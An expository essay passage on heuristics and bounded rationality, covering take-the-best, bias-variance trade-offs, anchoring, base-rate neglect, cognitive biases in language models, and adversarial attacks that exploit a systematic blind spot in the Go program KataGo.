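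They illustrate this with three decision procedures. One takes two seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, another takes five seconds for 0.5, and the last takes seven seconds for 0.7. If the deadline is known to be six seconds, the best program runs the five-second procedure. Suppose instead that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the system must then use the best answer it has finished. The seven-second procedure finishes in time 30 percent of the time, so it is worth 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The five-second procedure finishes in time half the time, so it is worth 0.25. Running the two-second procedure before it also gives 0.25, and no other sequence does better, so the best program does not need the seven-second procedure, even though that procedure is the most accurate.

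Bounded optimality gives no method for finding the best program. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, and Russell and Subramanian said they could not yet name the best one for chess. They proved optimality only for very simple systems. A claim that some heuristic is the best a machine can do is therefore usually a conjecture, which a better program would refute. The exact calculation for the fibre task is such a program, so the computation required does not justify the language model's mistake there.

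Psychologists have built a theory of human thought on the same idea. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths (2020) call it resource-rational analysis. According to the theory, people maximise expected utility minus a penalty for computation. A researcher describes a task, the mental operations available and the penalty for each, then works out the best strategy and compares it with what people do. In an essay on the website Edge, Griffiths connects the theory to Russell's bounded optimality and uses an example to show why it is needed. Humans have not found a cure for cancer, and an observer who ignored their limits might conclude that they do not care about finding one.

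Almost any behaviour is optimal under some set of costs, so a resource-rational explanation is convincing only if the researcher measures the costs independently or uses them to predict something new. The same caution applies to *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026), which interprets language models' changes of strategy on harder tasks as resource-rational.

### Take-the-best

A bolder claim, based on accuracy, is that a simple rule can be the better choice even with unlimited time. The best-known example is take-the-best, which Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996 as a model of how people judge which of two things is larger, faster or more common.

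The rule uses yes-or-no clues, called cues. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs in which it favours one option. For example, if one city is a regional capital and the other is not in 50 pairs, and the capital is the larger city in 45 of them, the cue's validity is 0.9. Take-the-best then has three steps:

1. Go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
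2. Stop at the first cue that distinguishes the two options.
3. Choose the option that this cue favours.

*Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same* gives the example of Milan and Modena. Milan is a regional capital and Modena is not, so a person using the rule picks Milan and ignores everything else they know about the two cities, even if they know twenty other facts. If neither city were a capital, they would move to the next cue, such as whether each has a football team in the top league.

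Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the rule's accuracy in 1999 on 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They compared the rule with tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option and weights them equally, and with multiple regression, which chooses the weights that best fit the known cases and allows for overlap between cues. They trained each method on half of the data and tested its predictions on the other half.

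Regression fitted the known half of the cases best but was the least accurate on the other half. Take-the-best was right about 71 percent of the time on these new cases, tallying 69 percent and regression 68 percent. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, while the other methods looked up 7.7. When they asked experienced decision theorists to guess the result, the theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, but it did about 3 points better.

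Regression is not a very strong benchmark, so later studies used more flexible methods. Henry Brighton (2006) compared take-the-best with nearest-neighbour methods, which rely on the most similar known cases, and with decision trees, which learn branching sequences of questions. Take-the-best predicted the populations of German cities better than these methods at every sample size, although the data covered only 83 cities. Gigerenzer and Brighton report a similar pattern in finance. Dividing money equally among the available funds requires no data, yet none of 14 optimising methods, each using ten years of stock prices, consistently earned better returns.

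A rule that uses little information can still be slow. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, found that people applied take-the-best more slowly than tallying and did worse with it under time pressure, apparently because it takes effort to attend to one cue and ignore the rest. When they changed the display so that the deciding cue was easier to find, the result reversed. A rule can therefore be justified on accuracy and still take too much time or effort to apply.

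### Why ignoring information can help

A rule of thumb can be more accurate than an estimate from data because prediction error includes variance as well as bias and noise. Suppose a shop wants to know how much a promotion adds to daily sales. The true effect is 1 unit, but sales vary for other reasons, so a measurement from a single day has a standard deviation of 2. The shop could ignore the promotion and assume an effect of 0. That estimate is always wrong by 1, so its squared error is 1, all of it from bias. The shop could instead average the measurements from *n* days, which gives an estimate with no bias and a variance of 4/*n*. After two days the variance is 2, so the shop does better to ignore its data. The two methods are equal after four days, and after 100 days the squared error of the average is 0.04.

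Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of varying flexibility to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves always fitted the sampled days better, but a curve of moderate flexibility best predicted the remaining days. Curves more flexible than that had partly fitted chance variation in the sample, which statisticians call overfitting.

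Take-the-best limits variance mainly by ignoring how the cues depend on one another. A modified version accounts for this dependence by ranking each later cue only on the pairs that earlier cues have left undecided. It fits the known cases better but usually predicts less well on real data, because it has to estimate each successive ranking from fewer pairs.

This advantage depends on the environment. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested both versions in two artificial environments where take-the-best has no bias. The original predicted better in one and worse in the other, and nearly all of the difference came from variance. They use the term ecological rationality for the view that a heuristic is good or bad only in relation to an environment. In some environments, ignoring cues loses no accuracy. If the cues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the last three add up to 7 and can never outweigh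 the first, so weighing all the cues gives the same answer as take-the-best. Take-the-best is most likely to do better than other methods when data are few and noisy, and it has no special merit elsewhere.

### The Bayesian reply

These results seem to conflict with a theorem that Good published in 1967. He showed that relevant evidence cannot lower the expected utility of someone who reasons by Bayes' rule, provided that collecting and using the evidence takes negligible resources. At worst, such a person can look at the evidence and make the same choice as before.

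The theorem has exceptions. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes a game between two players who do not know which of two situations they are in. The second player gets 2 if neither finds out, but at most 1.5 if she finds out and her opponent knows that she has, because the opponent then plays differently. But a city's population does not react to what a forecaster knows, so this exception cannot explain the success of take-the-best.

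Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, offer another explanation. Ordinary regression loses because it trusts a small sample completely. A Bayesian method combines the sample with a prior, meaning what it assumed before seeing the data. In the shop example, averaging two days' measurements gives a squared error of 2 and ignoring them gives 1. Multiplying the average by one third gives

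(2/3)² + (1/3)² × 2 = 0.67

which is better than both. A multiplier of 0 corresponds to an infinitely strong prior that the promotion has no effect, and a multiplier of 1 to having no prior.

Parpart and colleagues proved that tallying and take-the-best are extremes of this kind. For tallying, they start with a regression that is given the direction of each cue and has a prior that all the weights are near zero. As the prior becomes stronger, the weights shrink and their ratios approach one. Only the ratios matter when comparing two options, so in the limit all cues count equally, which is tallying. Take-the-best comes from a different prior, which suppresses information from the data about how the cues overlap. With no prior, the take-the-best model becomes ordinary regression, and the tallying model becomes a close relative of it.

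They then varied the strength of the prior on the same 20 data sets, and an intermediate strength gave the best predictions on every one. When the methods were given the directions of the cues in advance, even ordinary regression beat tallying. This suggests that regression did badly in the earlier comparisons partly because it sometimes got a cue's direction wrong.

The results undermine the claim that discarding information is ever ideal, but some practical reasons for using heuristics remain. Someone has to choose the strength of the prior, which takes data or judgment, and a badly chosen prior can do worse than a simple rule. Parpart and colleagues also set aside limits on computation. They allow that the intermediate methods may be too demanding for the brain, in which case heuristics would be approximations that take less computation. For a machine with a dozen cues, the extra computation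 takes a fraction of a second, so avoiding it is little reason to prefer the heuristic.

### What happens when the store is very large

More data reduce variance but not the bias of a fixed rule, so they weaken the argument that a rule of thumb should be used because it is more accurate. Parpart and colleagues found that take-the-best, a rule of thumb, predicted house prices better than regression after 20 training cases but worse after 100.

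A large store may still hold few examples relevant to a particular case. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite early work which found that tallying does well when there are at most ten cases per cue, the cues overlap and the outcome is hard to predict. A hospital with 100,000 patient records and 10,000 facts in each has only ten cases per fact, and those facts form almost 50 million pairs that might interact. For a patient with an unusual combination of drugs, relevant data may be as scarce as in the smallest psychology experiment. Even then, a method with a well-chosen prior should beat one that ignores the data. The argument from accuracy therefore supports only being cautious when evidence is thin, which a system can do without using a heuristic.

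The argument that rules of thumb save computing time holds up better. A larger store can make inference slower, and theorems that assume evidence is free to use don't apply when using it takes time. Faster hardware helps with any fixed task. With a five-second limit, for example, a tenfold increase in speed makes a 40-second analysis usable by cutting it to four seconds. But when a program has to check every combination of yes-or-no propositions, the same increase lets it handle only about three more propositions. Good rules of thumb will remain useful for open-ended questions, but each one has to be compared with the best alternative that would finish in time.

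### Rare and costly cases

Both arguments judge a rule by its average performance. The studies of take-the-best measure the share of correct answers, so a mistake about two cities of nearly equal size counts as much as a mistake about Milan and a village. A rule that is right 71 percent of the time gets the same score whether its errors fall where they hardly matter or where they matter most. Russell and Subramanian's main definition also averages performance over environments, weighted by how likely each one is. For larger problems, they also define a worst-case standard, which ranks programs by their lowest score in any environment of a given complexity, and the best program by that standard may not have the best average.

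An average can include rare disasters if the designer knows how common they are and how large the losses are. The one-second check, for example, was worth 1.8 per decision, against 1 for the full analysis. If one bad risk in a hundred actually causes a loss of 500 instead of 12, the check lets such a case through about once in 1,000 decisions, which lowers its value to about 1.3. The check is still the best choice on average, even though it occasionally allows a loss of 500 that the full analysis would have prevented.

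If the rare loss is 1,200, the check is worth only about 0.6 and the full analysis is better. But a designer who tries the check on 500 decisions has about a 61 percent chance of never seeing such a loss, and would then still believe the check is better.

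## How a useful shortcut produces a predictable error

The second premise is that heuristics produce systematic errors. We can support this by explaining how a shortcut works and using that explanation to predict the direction of its errors before looking at the results. A list of known blunders isn't enough, because every method makes some mistakes. Explanations that allow such predictions exist for at least six shortcuts. The clearest is for early chess programs, whose rules were short enough for a person to read.

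### Chess programs that stop looking

A chess program chooses a move by trying out its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. Each further half-move (a move by one player) multiplies the number of positions, so the best programs of the early 1970s stopped after about five and scored the resulting positions with a formula that mostly counted pieces. Such a program cannot take into account anything the formula fails to detect in the last position. Berliner (1973) named the resulting error the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*.

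*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) gives an example with a search of three half-moves. Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop, and nothing can save it. If the bishop retreats at once, Black advances a pawn to trap it, and the search correctly finds that White will lose the bishop. But White can first push a pawn that attacks a black knight. Black's best reply is to take the pawn, and the bishop's retreat is then the third half-move, where the search ends. In that last position the program checks only for pending captures, so it misses the pawn advance that traps the bishop, and the bishop seems safe.

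On the usual scale, a pawn is worth 1, a bishop 3 and a rook 5. The program compares an apparent loss of 1 with a loss of 3 and gives up the pawn. On its next turn the bishop is still trapped, so the program trades a rook for an opposing bishop, because a loss of 2 also looks better than a loss of 3. The program then loses the trapped bishop anyway. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves, until a winning position became hopeless.

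The rule makes the direction of the error predictable. The search treats a loss as avoided if it can be delayed past the last half-move searched, so the program gives up too much to delay losses. The same rule makes it too quick to take gains. In another of Berliner's positions, White can win a knight by advancing a pawn immediately. Two quiet bishop moves would instead force the pawn through to become a queen, but that happens beyond the third half-move, so the program takes the knight.

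A deeper search can fix the error in any particular position. Friedel (2020) reports in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* that a 2020 chess engine, given a thousandth of a second per move, easily won a position that many programs of the early 1980s would have failed to win. But Berliner objected that a deeper search only moves the horizon. One program of the 1960s searched its preferred line two half-moves further, which revealed threats that took one move to carry out but not slower ones.

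### Estimates that stop too close to the start

Anchoring has a similar explanation if people reach an estimate by correcting a first guess step by step. Suppose the true value is 50, the starting number is 100, and each step removes 20 percent of the remaining gap. After *n* steps the estimate is

50 + 50 × 0.8ⁿ

so three steps give 75.6. Someone who starts from 0 and takes three steps reaches 24.4. Each estimate leans towards its own starting number, and repeating the process from the same start doesn't help.

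By the value-of-computation rule, stopping early can still be the right policy when time is valuable, even though it leaves the estimate biased. The first step reduces the error by 10, the second by 8, the third by 6.4 and the fourth by 5.1. If the time for a step is worth 6 on the same scale, it is best to stop after three steps. If it is worth only 2, it is best to take eight, which bring the estimate to 58.4.

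Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, derived this bias towards the starting point from a standard computer algorithm, Markov chain Monte Carlo. The common version they had in mind repeatedly proposes a small random change to the current estimate. It always accepts a change to a more probable value and sometimes accepts one to a less probable value. After enough steps, each value comes up in proportion to its probability, whatever the starting point. Estimates from the early steps, called the burn-in, are still biased towards the starting point, and statisticians usually discard them. Lieder and colleagues found that reasonably accurate decisions are possible during the burn-in, so a reasoner under time pressure may do best to stop before it ends.

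This theory predicts that anchoring should grow as the penalty for taking time increases and shrink as the penalty for errors increases. Some evidence supports this. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich reported in 2006 that people adjusted less from a starting number of their own while memorising a string of eight letters. But in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with the wheel of fortune, paying for accuracy made no difference. Joseph Simmons and colleagues suggested in 2010 that payment helps only people who know which way to adjust, and that a random number may leave them unsure whether it is too high or too low. In two later experiments by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), people adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher, whether the starting number came from them or the experimenter. The evidence for the theory is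 strongest where people choose their own starting point, as in the multiplication task.

### A few samples, chosen for their stakes

The designer who tested the one-second check on 500 decisions had a good chance of never seeing the rare loss. Someone who has time to imagine only a few outcomes of an action can miss a rare one in the same way. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu illustrate this with Russian roulette in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*. In their example, the thrill of surviving has a value of 1 and a probability of 5/6, and death has a value of −10⁹ and a probability of 1/6. Someone who imagines outcomes as often as they really occur needs to imagine 51 of them to decline the game at least 99.99 percent of the time. If the chance of disaster is one in a million, they need to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have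 an even chance of considering the disaster at all.

One proposed method draws each outcome with a chance proportional to its probability multiplied by the size of its gain or loss. It then weights each sampled outcome by one divided by that size, to undo part of the distortion. A single sample is then enough to decline Russian roulette. The method is a form of importance sampling, a popular technique in computer science.

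The shortcut's estimates tend to be too extreme. With only one sample, the weight has no effect, because the weighted average of a single number is that number. The estimate for Russian roulette is therefore almost always −10⁹, when the true average is about −1.7 × 10⁸. This exaggeration does no harm, because declining to play is the right choice with either figure.

The shortcut can do harm when the expected gain and loss are closer in size. Suppose an action has a 99 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 1 percent chance of losing 60. It is worth 0.39 on average, so the system should take it. But the system samples each outcome in proportion to its probability times its size, which is 0.99 for the gain and 0.6 for the loss. A single sample is therefore the loss about 38 percent of the time, and the system then declines. These one-sample estimates average about −22. If the possible loss is 150,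 the action is worth −0.51, and the system correctly declines about 60 percent of the time. A system that samples outcomes at their true frequency would take this bad risk 99 times in 100. The shortcut thus leads the system to refuse more good risks but also to avoid more bad ones. Using more samples in each estimate reduces the bias.

To test the idea on people, Lieder and colleagues asked 100 participants how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and excluded 22 who failed attention checks. The more extreme the participants rated an event, the more they tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46. They overestimated the frequency of murder by a factor of 159 and underestimated that of moving home by 52 percent. News coverage could produce much of this pattern even if people didn't weight events by their stakes. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues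 found in 1978 that people overestimate causes of death more when the media cover them heavily, and someone who judged the frequency of murder by counting murders in the news would also overestimate it.

### Networks trained on a different mix of cases

Amortised inference saves time by doing the work in advance. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average error over the training cases. If the network is too small to fit all of them, leaving out an input that seldom made much difference increases the average error least.

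Suppose a factory has two machines, A and B. Five percent of A's items are defective and three percent of B's, and a network has to estimate the probability that a defective item came from A. In every training case, each machine made between 45 and 55 percent of the items, so the right answer lies between 57.7 and 67.1 percent. A network that ignores the shares and always answers 5/(5 + 3), or 62.5 percent, is never off by more than five points in these cases. Now suppose A makes only 1 percent of the items. The right answer is 0.0005/0.0302, or about 1.7 percent, but the network still answers 62.5 percent.

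This is base-rate neglect, and the network shows it without human examples to imitate. *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition* (2015) notes that complete neglect means treating all the possibilities as equally likely beforehand. Neglect can also be partial. A network that used the square root of the true prior odds, which gives the base rate half its proper weight on a logarithmic scale, would output about 14 percent.

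The figures for the second factory come from *DIAG* (2026), which used them to show the same shortcut in a language model. The model was first given a milder case in which A made 60 percent of the items. It answered 5/8 instead of 5/7, then checked its work by confirming that 5/8 and 3/8 add up to one. Any two shares calculated this way add up to one, so the check could not have revealed the mistake.

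A different training mix can reverse the error. If the machines' defect rates had been nearly equal in training and their shares had varied widely, leaving out the defect rates would have reduced accuracy the least, and the network would have relied too much on the base rate. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues proposed in 2020 that human judgment works the same way. In their theory, people with limited capacity learn how to make inferences from the problems they usually meet, and under-use whichever kind of information was uninformative in those problems. This could explain why some experiments find that people neglect base rates and others find that people rely on them too much.

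Limited capacity is only one source of error. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that a network with too little capacity cannot match the best answer for each case, but that too much capacity also hurts because it leads to overfitting. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) studies networks that learn to make predictions from artificial data sets. It divides their excess error on a new mix of cases into several parts, which come from the network's failure to match exact inference on its training mix, uncertainty that exact inference would also have had, changes in how common the familiar cases are, and cases the training never covered. A larger network can reduce the first part, but even a perfect match on the training mix would leave the others.

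### What comes to mind and what is easy to answer

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman called this heuristic availability. It avoids counting, and it usually works because common things are easier to recall. It fails when something other than frequency affects recall. In English, *k* is more common as the third letter of a word than as the first, but most people think the opposite because they can search their memory by first letter.

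Training makes a language model favour frequent text in a comparable way, even though the model has no separate memory of examples to search. In 2023 Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. It decoded 51 percent of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent when the answer was an unlikely one, although the decoding procedure is the same for both.

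Stopping inference early would bias a system's errors towards familiar answers. Suppose a partly decoded word could be either of two words, and the letters decoded so far favour the rarer one by 100 to 1. If the other word is 1,000 times as common in ordinary text, Bayes' rule still favours the common word by 10 to 1. Decoding the remaining letters would show which word is correct, but a system that stops early will usually answer with the common word, even when the rarer one is correct.

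Here the system relies on the base rate, whereas the factory network ignored it. This contrast invites Gigerenzer's complaint that a theory with a label for each outcome can explain anything. The two mechanisms support the premise only if they predict in advance which error will occur, and both do. The factory network neglects the base rate because base rates hardly varied in its training, and the decoder relies on word frequency because it has not finished using the evidence.

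In 2002, Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described another shortcut, attribute substitution, in which a person answers an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested language models on an example of this from logic. Suppose someone argues that all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the transparent gems might all be something else. Judging whether a conclusion is believable takes less work than judging whether it follows, and the answers are often the same. But the substitution makes people too generous to bad arguments for true conclusions and too harsh on good arguments for false ones. It can't happen when the same argument is about invented things called zints and thades, because people have no beliefs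 about them.

Image classifiers make a similar substitution when they rely on shortcut features. Suppose that 95 percent of the cows in a training set stand on grass and 95 percent of the camels stand on sand. A network that uses only the ground to tell them apart is right 95 percent of the time without learning the shape of either animal. It will classify almost every cow on a beach as a camel. Testing it on more pictures from the same collection won't reveal this problem, because their backgrounds follow the same pattern.

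### Copied from people or computed?

A simpler explanation for language models' human-like biases is that the models learned from text written by people who have those biases. If so, a model might reproduce anchoring without adjusting anything step by step, just as it might reproduce a common spelling mistake.

*Heuristic Reasoning in AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2024) distinguishes two ways a system comes to use a shortcut. In instrumental use, the system turns to a shortcut when the full calculation is too demanding or precision matters little. In mimetic absorption, it has picked up the shortcut from human text and interactions, and uses it whether or not it needs to.

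They used the conjunction fallacy to test for mimetic absorption. In 100 trials of the Linda problem with the name changed, the model never made the error. They then generated new cases, each with a woman's name, her occupation, an interest and a short paragraph about the interest. When they told the model that the woman had written the paragraph, it judged the occupation and interest together more probable than the occupation alone in 73 percent of trials. When they asked instead which description fitted the paragraph's author, the figure was 96 percent. Reminding the model that everyone who fits the longer description also fits the shorter one corrected its answer.

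Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the model had memorised how to answer the Linda problem and had otherwise absorbed the human fallacy, since these problems involve no heavy calculation. The claim about memorisation is convincing, but the claim about absorbing the fallacy is less so, because a network could also learn to judge how well a paragraph matches a description instead of judging probability because doing so takes less computation.

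To examine instrumental use, Mukherjee and Chang used a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is 0.99, no sensible player picks a number above 99, so none should pick one above 98.01, and so on. After 25 rounds of this reasoning, numbers up to about 78 are still possible. The answer approaches 0 only if the reasoning continues without end. Mukherjee and Chang told models to carry out a stated number of rounds, and counted an answer near 0 as a shortcut because it skips the calculation.

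GPT-4 took the shortcut more often than GPT-4-Turbo, which can handle about 16 times as much text at once. Use of the shortcut first fell and then rose as the number of rounds increased. Mukherjee and Chang interpret these results as a response to limited resources. But both models had room to write out the whole calculation, and they differed in training as well as capacity. The answer 0 is the textbook solution to the usual version of the game, and Mukherjee and Chang think this may have prompted the shortcut when there were few rounds. The rise in use at higher numbers of rounds is better evidence that the models used the shortcut instrumentally.

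Language models first learn from a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune them on examples of instructions and good answers, often followed by human ratings. To investigate at which stage biases arise, Itzhak and colleagues measured three of them before and after fine-tuning. One was the certainty effect, in which people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. They scored each bias from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning none. The certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.29 in the Mistral model and from 0 to 0.67 in a version of GPT-3 tuned with human feedback. One measure of belief bias, the influence of a conclusion's believability on judgments of logic, rose from −0.03 to 0.50 in the T5 model.

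A later experiment suggests that pretraining shapes these biases more than fine-tuning does, although the results above seem to implicate fine-tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated the training with three random seeds and measured 32 biases each time. Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. On a standard measure of how well items fall into groups, where 1 is a perfect fit, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

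Both scores are low, so pretraining explains the pattern better than the instructions do, but it doesn't explain most of it. The two findings are compatible, since fine-tuning can bring out tendencies that pretraining left in the network. But neither study shows whether the models copied their biases from human writing. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training text, and pretraining could instil a bias either by exposing the network to human errors or by rewarding a shortcut that predicts text with little computation.

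Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, trace such biases to human text, human feedback and the design of the network. Most language models can use only the preceding words when processing each word, so the order of the options can affect the answer even if nothing in the training text favours one order. A bias that arises this way is a side effect of the design and is neither copied nor computed. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, found patterns of internal activity that correspond to biases and could reduce biased answers by adjusting them. These patterns don't show whether a bias was copied or computed, because a copied habit would leave them too.

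Experiments could distinguish between the explanations by varying how much inference a problem requires while keeping the network and the wording as constant as possible. A bias that comes from stopping early should depend on the number of steps. In the anchoring example, the estimate is 75.6 after three steps, 63.1 after six and 56.7 after nine, and it should also shift when the starting number is further from the truth. There is no reason to expect a copied bias to follow this pattern, though it might disappear if the wording cues a textbook correction. The problems would have to be new, because a memorised answer could hide the bias, as it did in the Linda problem.

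A second test would remove the human examples. Researchers could train small networks on artificial data that contain only correct answers, and vary how informative the base rates are. If the networks neglect base rates when these were uninformative in training, and rely on them too much when the other evidence was uninformative, then they compute the biases themselves rather than copying them from people. Early chess programs come close to such a test, because they learned nothing from human games and the horizon effect followed from their search rule alone. So a machine can compute a systematic error of its own, but how much of a language model's bias arises this way is still unknown.

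Either origin supports the premise, because a copied bias is systematic too, but the difference matters for predicting the errors. The psychology of human judgment is a good guide to where models will go wrong if they copy their biases from people, but if they compute the biases themselves, some of their errors will be ones that no person makes.

### Who can predict the error

By 1983 Friedel could produce the horizon effect's errors on demand, although Berliner had described them as "unpredictable evaluation errors". In one test position against a commercial chess computer, Friedel had a king and a bishop and could take a knight for free, but Black's pawns would then have won the game. Friedel instead moved the king away and left the knight in danger. When the computer's search found that it would lose the knight, it gave up a pawn to push the loss beyond its horizon. It soon gave up another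 for the same reason, and the game was then a draw. Friedel knew the rule and chose the position, but an owner who merely played against the machine would have seen a strong opponent that occasionally threw pieces away for no apparent reason.

A heuristic produces a systematic error only over a particular range of cases. Ignoring the machines' shares, for example, causes little error when the shares are nearly equal. Predicting the error therefore requires knowing both the rule and the cases. This is difficult for a language model because nobody can write the rule down, and outsiders seldom know the training mix.

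The developer of the factory network knows that the two machines made similar shares of the items in the training data, and so can predict that the network will identify machine A as the source far too often at a plant where A makes 1 percent of the items. An engineer at that plant who has never seen the training data sees only the network's answer, 62.5 percent for A and 37.5 percent for B. These percentages add up to 100, so the engineer has no obvious reason to doubt them.

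## Systematic errors found in strong AI systems

The factory network was an invented example. To look for systematic errors in strong real systems, researchers need tasks where they can check both a system's overall strength and its individual judgments. In the board game Go, results against other players measure a program's strength, and the rest of the game shows whether a group of stones was really safe.

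### How a weak program beat a superhuman one

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, combines a neural network with a search. The network quickly suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the search improves on both by exploring possible continuations. Each step of the search is called a visit. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

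In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker trained against fixed copies of KataGo, using about 14 percent of the computation that had gone into KataGo itself. It had access to the KataGo network's evaluation of any position, but not to the network's internal settings. The attacker won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, but it was not a better Go player, since it lost to human amateurs.

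The adversarial program won by repeatedly leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the program's stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99 percent, and it often collapsed only one move before the capture. Go players had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

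A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Several other leading Go programs make the same error, and other players have used the trick against them.

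Raising KataGo's search to ten million visits per move, about 2,400 times as many, still left the attacker winning 72 percent of games, down from 97 percent. The 72 percent figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent. A search of that size takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The extra search probably helps so little because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so it repeats the network's misjudgment until it gets close to the capture.

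An earlier attack by the same team is weaker evidence of bad judgment. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo with search turned off by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. Those rules count stones that human players would agree to remove as dead. The attack stopped working when the team prevented KataGo from passing too early.

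### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker could not win any of 50 games against a new network that used only a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47 percent of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

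*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In the first, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The second used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small patches of the board. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge a group's safety by a local method that fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it played at the level of top humans when it used 32,768 visits per move.

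New attackers beat every defence. The table shows how often they won with ring attacks. The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defender | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
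| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on more ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer's losses are evidence against the developer's explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is that these programs learn by playing against copies of themselves, though it could also be a more general limitation of neural networks. The defenders learned to handle the rings they had trained on but not the general rule, even though the different rings look much alike to a person and are equally easy for a person to defend against.

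The defences did make attacks harder. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Some of the new attacks also worked only when the defender searched little. One attacker beat the nine-round defender 81 percent of the time at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Another beat the December 2023 network in 91 percent of games at 512 visits without using a ring, by inducing KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, but it was less effective against deeper search. The ring weakness is the more robust finding because it persisted across network types and large amounts of search.

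These results are more than two years old. The KataGo project released stronger networks in March and April 2026, but nobody appears to have published a test of them against the ring attack. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites the attacks as evidence of imperfections in such programs but does not repeat them. Greater strength alone is little reason to think the weakness has gone, since the 2022 network was already superhuman.

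In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo by two games to one. He started each game with a two-stone advantage and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he won the deciding game by avoiding fights and holding territory. His victory is therefore not evidence about the ring weakness, and KataGo remains so strong that the best human player needed a head start.

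### Language models and the classic tests

Researchers first looked for systematic errors in language models by giving them psychologists' tests. In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, made the Linda error. Gaurav Suri and colleagues found anchoring and conjunction errors in its successor, GPT-3.5. Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that ChatGPT made many of the earlier models' intuitive errors much less often, and that the later GPT-4 answered more than 90 percent of such questions correctly.

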